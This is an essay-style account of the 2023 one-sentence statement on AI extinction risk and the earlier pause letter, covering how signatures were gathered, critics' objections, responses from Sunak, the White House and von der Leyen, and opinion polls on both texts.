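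A cautious researcher who will sign only after seven friends have signed will say no if she is asked while the list is empty, and so will those friends if they also want others to sign first. All of them might have signed a month later. Hendrycks started with people who were willing to sign first. Their signatures encouraged the next group to sign, which in turn helped persuade the group after that.

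According to Roose, the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. By late May, the names of signatories were being used to attract others. Tegmark emailed Brena under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", called the text "new and concise", and told him it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize" debate about AI's most severe risks. Anthony Aguirre told Brownell that the Future of Life Institute had contacted people in its network because the statement reflected a shared goal.

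The organisers also avoided some refusals. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning in Canada, had emphatically refused when Bengio asked him to sign the pause letter. Nobody asked him to sign the extinction statement, and he guessed that this was because his answer was already clear. Sutton objected that both texts were a deliberate effort to shift the Overton window, and the organisers did intend that.

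This way of recruiting makes the list less useful as a measure of opinion. The center did not publish how many people declined, and it is hard to count those nobody asked because they seemed likely to decline. The signatures are also not independent, since the person who waited for seven friends to sign was relying partly on their judgement. This hardly matters for creating common knowledge, because the late signer has still said publicly that the risk deserves attention. But more than 350 signatures gathered this way are weaker evidence that the risk is real than 350 experts reaching the same conclusion separately.

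### The people on the list

The center's press release groups the prominent signatories by their credentials. It first lists the chief executives of three frontier labs, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It then lists people who wrote the standard textbooks: Russell and Peter Norvig on AI in general, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning. The staff counted three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. They also cited David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, whom they described as scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and every version of GPT, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

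Each group of signatories helped answer an objection. Critics had for years told worried outsiders that they did not understand the technology, but this was hard to say to signatories who had written the field's textbooks. The pandemic and nuclear experts made the comparison of AI with their own fields look less presumptuous. The signatures of professors from Chinese universities, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, suggested that the concern was not confined to the West. They were only a weak answer to the claim that China would never slow down, because professors do not decide what Chinese companies or ministries do.

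The two lists differed most in their signatories from the big labs. As of 30 March, Fortune could find nobody from OpenAI who had signed the pause letter. The extinction statement's signatories from OpenAI included Altman, Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed the statement, as did its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, who had signed the AAAI presidents' letter that spring. Bengio, Russell, Barto and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI were among those who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

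The Center for AI Safety's page lists Hinton first, followed by Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Putting two scientists ahead of the executives made it harder to present the statement as an industry campaign, although critics soon did. The page labels each name "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and Altman, unlike Hassabis and Amodei, is in the second group. Bill Gates is eighth. Pranksters had put false signatures for Altman and Gates at the top of the pause letter in March, but the signatures on this statement, published two months later, had been checked.

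The current page differs slightly from the May 2023 version. It describes Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023, according to TIME. It also includes another Turing Award winner, Joseph Sifakis, whom the staff did not mention in May.

The center's staff added to the press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Organisers rarely name those who haven't signed, and doing so put some pressure on Meta. It was also fair to readers, who might otherwise have assumed that the whole industry agreed. Roose noted that Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by that Tuesday. His absence was unsurprising because he had publicly dismissed such fears.

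Musk's absence was harder to explain, since he had signed the pause letter and had been warning about AI for years. Forum users speculated that the organisers had been unable to reach him, that he had not found time to sign, or that they had not asked him because he was too controversial. If Musk and Hendrycks had fallen out, it must have been brief, because Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser by July. Whether or not the organisers planned it, Musk's absence meant that journalists had to begin their stories with someone else.

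### Checking the names

The center's staff verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to the press release. Email confirmation shows that the signer can read messages at the address given, which is good evidence of identity if the address belongs to a university or company but poor evidence if anybody could have set it up. Personal contact is more reliable, and Hendrycks already knew that many of the leading signatories were genuine because he had approached them individually. The staff finished checking before publication, a far easier job than the Future of Life Institute's because there were only a few hundred names.

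This caused delays. Soon after the launch, a forum user complained that no new names had appeared since at least the day before the announcement. He wrote that people he might ask to sign would not see their names on the page, and that he had already heard that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. He was especially annoyed because this was the second time that people worried about existential risk had run such a project without a proper way to accept and verify signatures. A helper replied that a team had been working on it since the launch and that new names had been added.

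A delay of a few days does much less damage than a false signature from LeCun. The forum user also observed that few academics will ever work with Hinton or Hassabis, and that it would help them more to know who at their own university had signed. The preamble had promised this kind of common knowledge. A doctoral student who sees a famous name learns that the subject is respectable, but she also needs to know which professors nearby she can talk to about it. For that purpose, the hundreds of lesser-known names awaiting verification could have been more useful than the ones in the headlines.

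### The weeks before 30 May

Hinton had worked for Google since 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left, and he said he did so to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He was well suited to be the first name on the list because he had helped to invent the technology, no longer had an employer to protect, and could sign as an emeritus professor of the University of Toronto.

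Brownell reports that Hinton's departure also drew criticism from some former colleagues, who were outraged that he had not spoken up when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Their complaint about his priorities is reasonable, but it has little bearing on whether he is right about extinction.

Politicians were paying attention to the AI companies in the same weeks. Roose reports that Altman and Amodei were among the AI executives who met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss regulation. Altman called for regulation in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that. A week later, OpenAI published the blog post proposing an international agency.

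Altman gave up very little by signing the statement. He had already told senators that the danger was serious enough for the government to intervene, and the 22 words did not commit him to any particular intervention. In March the institute had asked him to stop training larger models, which would have meant giving up a great deal. Because signing required so little, it was possible to get signatures from the heads of the labs, but those signatures are also weaker evidence of what they were prepared to do.

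According to DW, the center published the statement to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where officials expected to discuss AI regulation. DW does not quote an organiser, however, and Hendrycks's account suggests that the date depended at least partly on when enough people had signed. He said some of the top signatories took longer than he had expected, but would not name them. Either way, the timing was convenient. Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe because he thought the EU's planned rules went too far, and had then partly withdrawn the threat. He could disagree with officials over an actual law and still sign a request that they make the risk of extinction a priority.

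## How the press, critics and officials received the one-sentence statement

The 30 May statement was easier for reporters to cover than the March letter. Executives building the most advanced AI systems had signed a warning about human extinction, and its full text fitted into one paragraph of a news article. Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of industry leaders racing to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks. Fortune (2023) also stressed that even the people leading the AI boom were worried.

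Nearly all the headlines in May mentioned the harm that AI was supposed to cause. The March headlines had left it out and focused on Musk, a ban and a quarrel among researchers. The New York Times attributed the warning of a "risk of extinction" to "industry leaders", DW to "top AI executives", and Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) to "AI leaders". The BBC's headline used "experts", a fairer description of a list that began with two scientists and included many professors. However, the statement made news because executives had signed it, since professors had been warning about AI for years.

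The May statement made no demand, so its opponents had to argue differently from critics of the March letter. Andrew Ng had called the letter's proposed moratorium a terrible idea, and Altman had corrected its drafters about GPT-5. Hardly anyone was going to argue that governments should neglect a real risk of extinction, so opponents of the statement had to say that the risk was not real or that something was wrong with the people warning about it. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, did both in a tweet quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), calling the claim "BS" and the statement "a 'look at me' by software people". Most critics concentrated on the signatories.

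### Publicity and regulatory capture

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the DAIR Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, like a man in a bar who shouts "hold me back!" He was kinder in an email to the magazine: "They mean well. Most of them." An essay in Undark argued that fear could help sales, because if a technology is powerful enough to end human existence, the people working on it must be doing something important.

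This is plausible, but a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Hinton had just left Google and had no product to sell. The suspicion has lasted anyway, as the reaction to Hubinger's September 2026 post showed. The post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, but Axios pointed out that Hinton and Musk had been giving similar odds for years.

A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated about a link between the campaign and AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation in the past and then had a say when the laws were written. The center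 didn't immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding, but that proves little because it was a small organisation on its busiest day.

The critics had in mind the government licences that Altman favoured. Licences would not simply benefit OpenAI, since they would put it under official oversight. But a large company can afford the lawyers and audits that a licence requires, while a new competitor may not be able to. Altman's threat to leave Europe also fits the charge fairly well, since it suggests that he wanted regulation but not the regulation Europe was writing. It fits equally well with an honest belief that the European rules were bad.

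Supporters of the statement replied that most signatories were academics, and one drew a chart to show it. A professor at a public university gains nothing when a start-up fails to get a licence. This is a good answer to the claim that the statement was an industry front, but it does not address what the companies might do with the academics' support. Professors also have interests of their own. The Undark essay predicted that efforts to reduce extinction risk would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. One supporter conceded that a professor can sign a text about extinction and then change nothing, whereas he could do something about present harms to which his own work contributes.

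The statement's 22 words do not mention licences or any other rule, so the charge of regulatory capture rests entirely on what some signatories were asking for elsewhere. In remarks that Salon quoted, the journalist Natasha Lomas saw a commercial motive for not requesting a pause, arguing that a pause would have put OpenAI's lead at risk, while a request for "risk mitigation" would not. Two months earlier, critics had suspected people of signing the pause letter to hold OpenAI back. Almost any proposal about AI will suit somebody's business, so a signatory's financial interest justifies checking the argument but not rejecting it.

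### "Time to put the brakes on"

Many readers wondered why people who feared a technology kept building it. PC Gamer joked about this in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. Goudarzi (2023) made the point more soberly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose president had signed the pause letter. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami, over which people have little control, and that if it is causing existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on".

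Most of the signatories can answer the question easily. Many were not building advanced AI, and Bengio and Russell had asked the labs to stop two months before. The question is harder for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone only hands its lead to a less careful competitor. That may be true, but it does not explain why a chief executive could not call for everyone to stop together. The Future of Life Institute had proposed this in March, and none of the three signed.

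An executive could also answer that the risk is small, the benefits are large and the right course is to build carefully. The word "mitigating" leaves room for this view, which is coherent, although everyone else would also bear the risk without having been asked. Readers could not tell which answer any executive would give, because the organisers had not asked the executives to choose.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

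Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, tweeted that "AI bros" were screaming about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. She recommended pulling off the mask, as in Scooby-Doo. DAIR recirculated its March reply to the pause letter unchanged because its complaint was the same.

People working in AI raised the objection as well as long-standing critics of the industry. Lajoie and Sridhar, both members of Mila, the institute Bengio had founded, criticised the focus on a rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said in June that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time". His remark is weak evidence against the capture theory, since at least one chief executive saw no advantage in the subject.

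Hendrycks answered that society should deal with both. He told reporters that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he saw no reason why regulators could not also manage the "urgent, ongoing harms". This was consistent with his organisation's press release, which mentioned misinformation and malicious use, and its list of eight kinds of AI risk, which included personalised disinformation and people's growing dependence on machines.

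Hendrycks is clearly right in principle, since governments run vaccination campaigns and negotiate arms treaties at the same time. But he had told Roose that a long list of interventions would dilute the message. If attention is so scarce that 30 proposals weaken one another, a front page about extinction may also weaken a campaign about stolen artwork. He can't easily cite scarce attention to justify a short text and then dismiss the same point when critics raise it. The critics needed to show that officials who worried about extinction did less about other harms, but in the first days they mostly assumed it. The argument has continued in much the same form. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still put more urgent harms first, partly because researchers' resources were shrinking.

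### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan on urgency

The most careful critique appeared on the day the statement was published, on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future AI system wiping out humanity. They did not accept that reducing this chance was a global priority, because they reserved that term for problems that are both important and urgent. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan had already criticised the pause letter with Sayash Kapoor.

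They found the phrase "risk from AI" ambiguous but took it to imply a machine acting on its own. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do the same harm, and much sooner, and that focusing on the machine could even make the human danger worse. In their view, history shows that the greatest risks from technology come from people who use their control of it to accumulate power and wealth. They thought the executives who had signed were best placed to do that, and that the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen their position. The three were wary of anyone who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters".

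Some critics asked why the statement placed extinction by AI beside dangers that already existed. They said that Covid was still spreading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination.

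Lazar and his co-authors doubted that most signatories believed this. They thought most of them expected runaway AI to be some way off and to require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, more weight should go to the harms AI was already doing, the inequality it was sure to worsen, and the help it could give to governments and companies that wanted to curb people's freedom. Society could start on these problems now. They also asked why anyone would trust society to handle future risks if it would not do the hard work on present ones.

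The three also wanted people to talk less about what to fear and more about what to do. They recommended institutions that could reduce existing risks and adapt to new ones, a precautionary approach to dangers that had not yet appeared, and more influence for groups missing from what they called "this AI power list". They wrote that the future of AI was within our collective control, so the public should be asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for creating a godlike AI, as well as which rules it ought to follow.

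The argument's weak point is that it poses a choice between shutting down now and attending to other things first. A problem's urgency depends on how long it takes to prepare as well as on how soon the problem arrives. Hendrycks made this point with his comparison to early nuclear scientists. If safety research or a treaty needs 20 years, a danger 20 years away is urgent today. And nobody can be confident that the decisive advance is far off if it can't be anticipated.

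The three critics also read "from AI" more narrowly than the words require. The Center for AI Safety's own list of dangers included chemical weapons designed with AI, so the critics and the organisers disagreed less on this point than the article suggests, though the critics were probably right about what most newspaper readers would imagine.

Their best argument is that a regulator that has learned to inspect today's systems and punish companies for lying about them will be better prepared for more dangerous ones. People could sign the statement and still accept this argument, and Hendrycks had also called for setting up institutions early. Their question about a democratic majority goes further than anything in the letter or the statement, since a firm "no" would mean never building such systems.

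### What Bruce Schneier thought he had signed

A final complaint was that the statement was too vague to commit anyone to anything. The best evidence for this came from Schneier, a signatory, who wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after publication that the press coverage had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he had understood the statement to mean that.

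When he signed the statement, Schneier was thinking of a talk he had given in April about humans becoming too powerful for their systems of governance. He had listed AI alongside synthetic biology and nuclear weapons in that talk, so a sentence that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war looked familiar. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics struck him as "a really low bar". He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison. He also agreed with Lazar and his colleagues that more urgent risks deserved more weight, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

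Schneier's misreading of the 22-word statement was a natural one. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war softened the word "extinction", and as a result he overlooked it. He had also written in a 2018 book that he was less worried about AI than about simpler technologies already in use, so anyone who knew his work might have wondered why he had signed.

His case weakens the statement as a source of common knowledge. A researcher who saw his name on 30 May would have wrongly concluded that a leading security expert took the risk of extinction seriously. Only one of the more than 350 signatories is known to have publicly admitted this mistake, and most AI researchers on the list could hardly have missed the word "extinction". Others may have had private reservations, since people have little reason to announce that they misread something.

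Newspapers also differed over what the statement meant. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, the print edition of Metro, a free British newspaper, said the experts feared job losses and political upheaval rather than machines deciding to kill us. If the commenter copied it correctly, Metro's account was close to the opposite of what Hinton was saying in public. A longer statement could have ruled out this reading, but it would also have lost some signatories.

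### London, Washington and Brussels

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter the day it was published, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted them to be reassured. STV News reported that he had discussed AI at the recent G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with President Biden the following week.

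Sunak announced no new measure. His government had published a white paper in March that left AI to existing regulators, who were to "consider principles" such as safety and transparency. It had also promised nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer and other help for British AI developers. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) contrasted the warning with this "keenly light touch" approach. A week later, LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported that Sunak appeared to accept the comparison but wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

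Sunak already knew of concerns about extinction risk from AI before the statement came out. He had met the heads of the leading labs the week before, and a forum post from that time is titled *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. Lazar and his co-authors also noted that 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk before the statement's release. Altman and Hassabis could tell Sunak their fears directly, but the statement gave him something to share with everyone else.

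At the White House daily briefing on 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the warning of human extinction seriously. "Yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," Kirby said, according to the White House transcript. He said the administration had taken AI's promise and its challenges seriously since coming into office, mentioned the recent meeting with chief executives, and said the president wanted a strong partnership between government and industry.

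Nobody laughed this time, as Jean-Pierre and the press had in March when a reporter recited Yudkowsky's prediction of the end of the world, although a question about several hundred experts was always likely to be taken more seriously. The substance of the response had changed little. Kirby promised nothing, did not use the word "extinction" and pointed to work already under way, much as Jean-Pierre had done. Later in the same briefing, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre for the president's top priority overall. She said he had "multiple issues" to deal with and named the economy, the climate and the budget, but not AI.

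Ursula von der Leyen made the most prominent use of the one-sentence statement that year. According to a 10 September report on her G20 summit remarks, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023), she found it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate. Some did, including Altman, but the signatories had not asked for regulation in the one-sentence statement. Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, she read out the whole sentence and attributed it to hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts".

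Von der Leyen (2023) then set out her own programme in *2023 State of the Union Address*, calling for a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and "guiding innovation". The guardrails were the AI Act, which she asked Parliament and the member states to adopt quickly. For governance, she wanted an international panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. For innovation, she announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

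The supercomputers were the only new initiative she announced in this part of the speech, and they would help more companies build AI. A signatory who feared the spread of powerful systems might have been dismayed to hear this a few minutes after she read his warning aloud. But she had quoted the warning accurately, and wanting to reduce the risk of extinction is compatible with wanting to help European start-ups. The signatories had given no view on who should have access to large computers. The expert panel fitted the statement better, since a body that assesses the risks of AI could at least tell governments how seriously to take the risk of extinction.

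### What the missing demand gained and cost

Leaving out a demand made the statement easy to quote. Newspapers printed the whole text, Sunak could share it in a tweet, and von der Leyen could read it to a parliament in about ten seconds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) still reproduced it in full in February 2024. The pause letter was too long to quote whole, so other people chose which parts to repeat.

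The statement also won the signatures of the lab heads, whose names made the headlines and affected its reception more than its brevity did. If only academics had signed the same 22 words, reporters would have had much less reason to treat the statement as news, and critics would have had less reason to suspect a marketing campaign. The organisers probably could not have got the press coverage without also raising that suspicion.

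Because the statement named no remedy, anybody could attach one, as Kirby and von der Leyen did. Critics did the same when they treated the statement as a request for the licences Altman had proposed. After Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued that people with other intentions were exploiting warnings that might have been made in good faith.

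A demand would not necessarily have prevented this. UNESCO and the White House had responded to the pause letter's very specific demand in March by leaving it out and recommending their own policies, but anyone who had read the letter could see the omission and ask about it. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He then told his audience that this was not a risk people needed to lose sleep over now. A reporter could have asked whether that was the right attitude to a global priority, but could not have accused him of refusing anything the signatories had asked for.

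## What changed in the following months and what can be credited to either text

By the time Sunak's summit opened on 1 November 2023, seven months after the pause letter came out, no lab had paused in response to the letter. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023) reported that autumn that Google was about to release Gemini, and that OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3 and was planning visual upgrades for GPT-4.

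Max Tegmark nevertheless told Albergotti in September that he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter", because it had started a conversation that people badly needed. He pointed out that the Senate had begun to hold hearings, politicians now felt comfortable asking about the subject, and people outside AI were objecting to "tech bros" deciding the future. He also said poll results had changed since the letter, and cited a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

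Tegmark's best example is the Senate, where the six-month pause came up at the hearing on 16 May. But senators would probably have summoned Altman anyway, because millions of people were using his product. The claim about polls is weaker, because the earliest known poll on a pause quoted the letter, leaving no earlier figure to compare it with, and later polls mostly found less support. A letter with 30,000 signatures was also almost certain to meet the aim of opening a conversation, and Tegmark did not say what would have counted as failure.

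By September Tegmark was also describing the pause differently. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, under which companies would have to wait until they had shown a system was safe. Agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause", he said in remarks quoted by The Decoder. A pause of this kind is easier to defend than a fixed six months, but governments would have to act first, and he said the United States had no such rules at all. When Albergotti asked whether another letter was needed, Tegmark answered that the ideas were there and politicians had to act on them.

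### What the extinction statement made easier to say

The organisers of the extinction statement had promised less. They wanted to open up discussion and let worried experts know how many others shared their concern. Some of the best evidence that this happened comes from an EA Forum post that autumn, in which Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gabe complained that people in AI safety were hiding their views. But the two also wrote that existential risk was "going mainstream" and that a person could now talk about it and "not be a weirdo". They did not credit the statement or anything else for the change.

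Dario Amodei is a more ambiguous case. After signing the 22-word statement, he was much franker on a podcast, where he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25 per cent. But a commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post noted that Amodei had given no such estimate when he testified to the Senate, although he had known about the risk for years. Perhaps chief executives now found it easy to discuss extinction with an interviewer but still awkward to raise it with legislators.

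Policy advocates used the statement. Miotti's *Taking control*, written for the British summit though the current copy is dated 2025, quotes it near the start as proof that leading researchers and three chief executives recognised the danger. The paper then proposes measures that many signatories would have rejected, including a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about the size of ChatGPT's. It also quotes an essay in which Bengio and Privitera argue that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether and how to build human-level AI. That phrase comes from the pause letter, so some of the letter's language outlasted its demand for a pause.

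The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group that Daniel Colson founded in 2023, quotes only the first half of the sentence on its website, leaving out the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. It names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories and claims that AI leaders are "unanimously" sounding the alarm. They were not unanimous, since Meta's leaders did not sign.

### Polls on the pause and on the sentence

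Pollsters put both proposals to the American public within days. YouGov (2023) asked about the pause on 3 April, in a question that mentioned "more than 1,000 technology leaders" and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It found that 41 per cent strongly supported a pause, 28 per cent somewhat supported one and 18 per cent gave no opinion. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause again in mid-April, presenting arguments from both sides, and in June it polled the exact wording of the extinction sentence. The AI Policy Institute used the same sentence in a July survey, which it announced under the title *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It also asked those voters about a pause required by law. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a round-up of the year's polls, gives the exact figures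 for that question.

| Date in 2023 | People asked | Question | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause, mentioning the letter | 69% | 13% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April | A third of 1,000 US adult citizens | The same question | 61% | 19% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April | Another third | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April | The remaining third | Six-month pause, mentioning the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | YouGov |
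| Mid-April | 2,444 US adults | Pause, with both sides' views | 51% | 25% | Rethink Priorities |
| 2–3 June | 2,407 US adults | Extinction sentence | 59% | 26% | Rethink Priorities |
| 18–21 July | 1,001 US voters | Extinction sentence | 70% | not given | AI Policy Institute |
| 18–21 July | The same voters | Legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% | AI Impacts |

More people supported a pause than opposed one in every version of the question, but the questions were milder than the letter. YouGov asked about pausing "some kinds of AI development", which could have made people think of deepfakes or killer robots, and for six months rather than at least six months. Pollsters could test the extinction statement unaltered because it was short, but they could hardly ask about the letter's demand without explaining GPT-4 and training runs.

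YouGov's second survey randomly assigned people to one of three wordings, the first two of which differed in whether they mentioned the letter and its signatories. Support was 61 per cent among people who read about the letter and 57 per cent among those who did not. With roughly 333 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the backing of a thousand technology leaders changed many minds, although many respondents may already have heard of the letter.

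The drop from 69 to 61 per cent within about a week, on identical wording, is harder to explain. YouGov had changed the order of its questions and polled citizens instead of all adults, and the first burst of news had passed. Results for this question continued to vary. AI Impacts' round-up includes one YouGov poll with 56 per cent in favour and another with 80 per cent. In the second, supporters and opponents add up to 99 per cent, so it seems almost nobody could answer "not sure".

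Surveys about the extinction sentence also differ. The AI Policy Institute, which had an interest in a high result, surveyed voters rather than all adults. Its press release gives two different figures, 83 and 86 per cent, for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts warned that the institute was an advocacy organisation and that Rethink Priorities might also have an agenda.

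Two later surveys at Harvard reused the extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of 273 undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Rethink Priorities had found disagreement most common among people aged 18 to 24, but a majority of them still agreed, so youth does not fully explain the Harvard figure.

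Kestin and Soares asked people at a public talk in March 2026 whether they agreed with the extinction statement, before and after Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent. Kestin and Soares suggest that the gap between this audience and the 2023 public is consistent with growing concern as AI improved. That is true, but people who choose to attend a talk about such a book don't represent the public, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The results are some evidence of how a talk can affect a willing audience, but they are not reliable evidence of a trend since 2023.

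### Agreeing with a sentence

The July survey is the most useful for comparing the two texts because the same people answered both questions. Of the 1,001 voters, 70 per cent agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority and 49 per cent supported a legally enforced pause, so at least 21 per cent agreed with the statement without supporting the pause. AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* found more support for other remedies than for a pause, with 64 per cent favouring licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models, and 65 per cent wanting developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

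Respondents can call something a priority without giving anything up. The extinction statement does not mention higher prices, slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI, or specify what should take lower priority. A question about a pause at least hints at giving something up. AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

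Many of these opinions were also newly formed. In YouGov's second April poll, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but earlier in the same survey only 43 per cent had said the same about it ending for any reason. These answers are inconsistent, because "any reason" includes AI. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a specific story more likely than the general case that contains it. Estimates of the risk also varied widely. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15 per cent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, though the most common answer was around 1 per cent, and AI Impacts mentions another survey with a median of 1 per cent.

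Disagreement with the sentence is no better a guide to policy. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed a new sample about the sentence and asked people to explain their answers. About 31 per cent disagreed. Of these, 36 per cent said other priorities mattered more, often climate change, which the organisers had left out of the sentence. Another 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought AI was not yet a threat.

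Many objected to the comparison, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The researchers pointed out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. Some people who rejected the statement could therefore approve of a government licensing AI developers, though pausing the developers' work would disappoint many who had agreed with it.

### The summit and the executive order

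The two biggest official actions of the autumn came within three days of each other. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. At Britain's AI summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Each action has a connection to one of the two texts, though this does not show that the text caused it. The pause letter had asked for tracking of highly capable systems and for watermarks, and the order addressed both. Britain announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement was published.

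Eight days is little time to conceive a summit, however, and Sunak had met the heads of the leading labs the week before the statement. There were also other causes that spring. Officials could try GPT-4 for themselves, Hinton's departure from Google had made the news, and the companies were lobbying for some of the measures the pause letter proposed. The White House had already begun its work on AI before the letter.

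Public caution about AI also predated both texts. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* describes a survey of 13,350 people in Europe and the United States in January and February 2023, which found that Americans had become more likely since 2018 to say that AI needs careful management. In a Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022, 82 per cent of American adults favoured government regulation. Support for an FDA-like agency seems to have risen, from 55 per cent in a Monmouth University poll in January 2023 to 70 per cent when Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April. But the two pollsters recruited people differently, and both GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared between the polls.

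Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement for the extinction statement. In April, 71 per cent of Americans worried about AI a little at most. In June, just after the statement, 68 per cent did, and the researchers could not rule out that nothing had changed. Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing fell in the same period, so the three events together had little effect on how much ordinary people worried. The statement was not aimed at people's daily lives, but anyone who credits it with changing the public mood has to explain this result.

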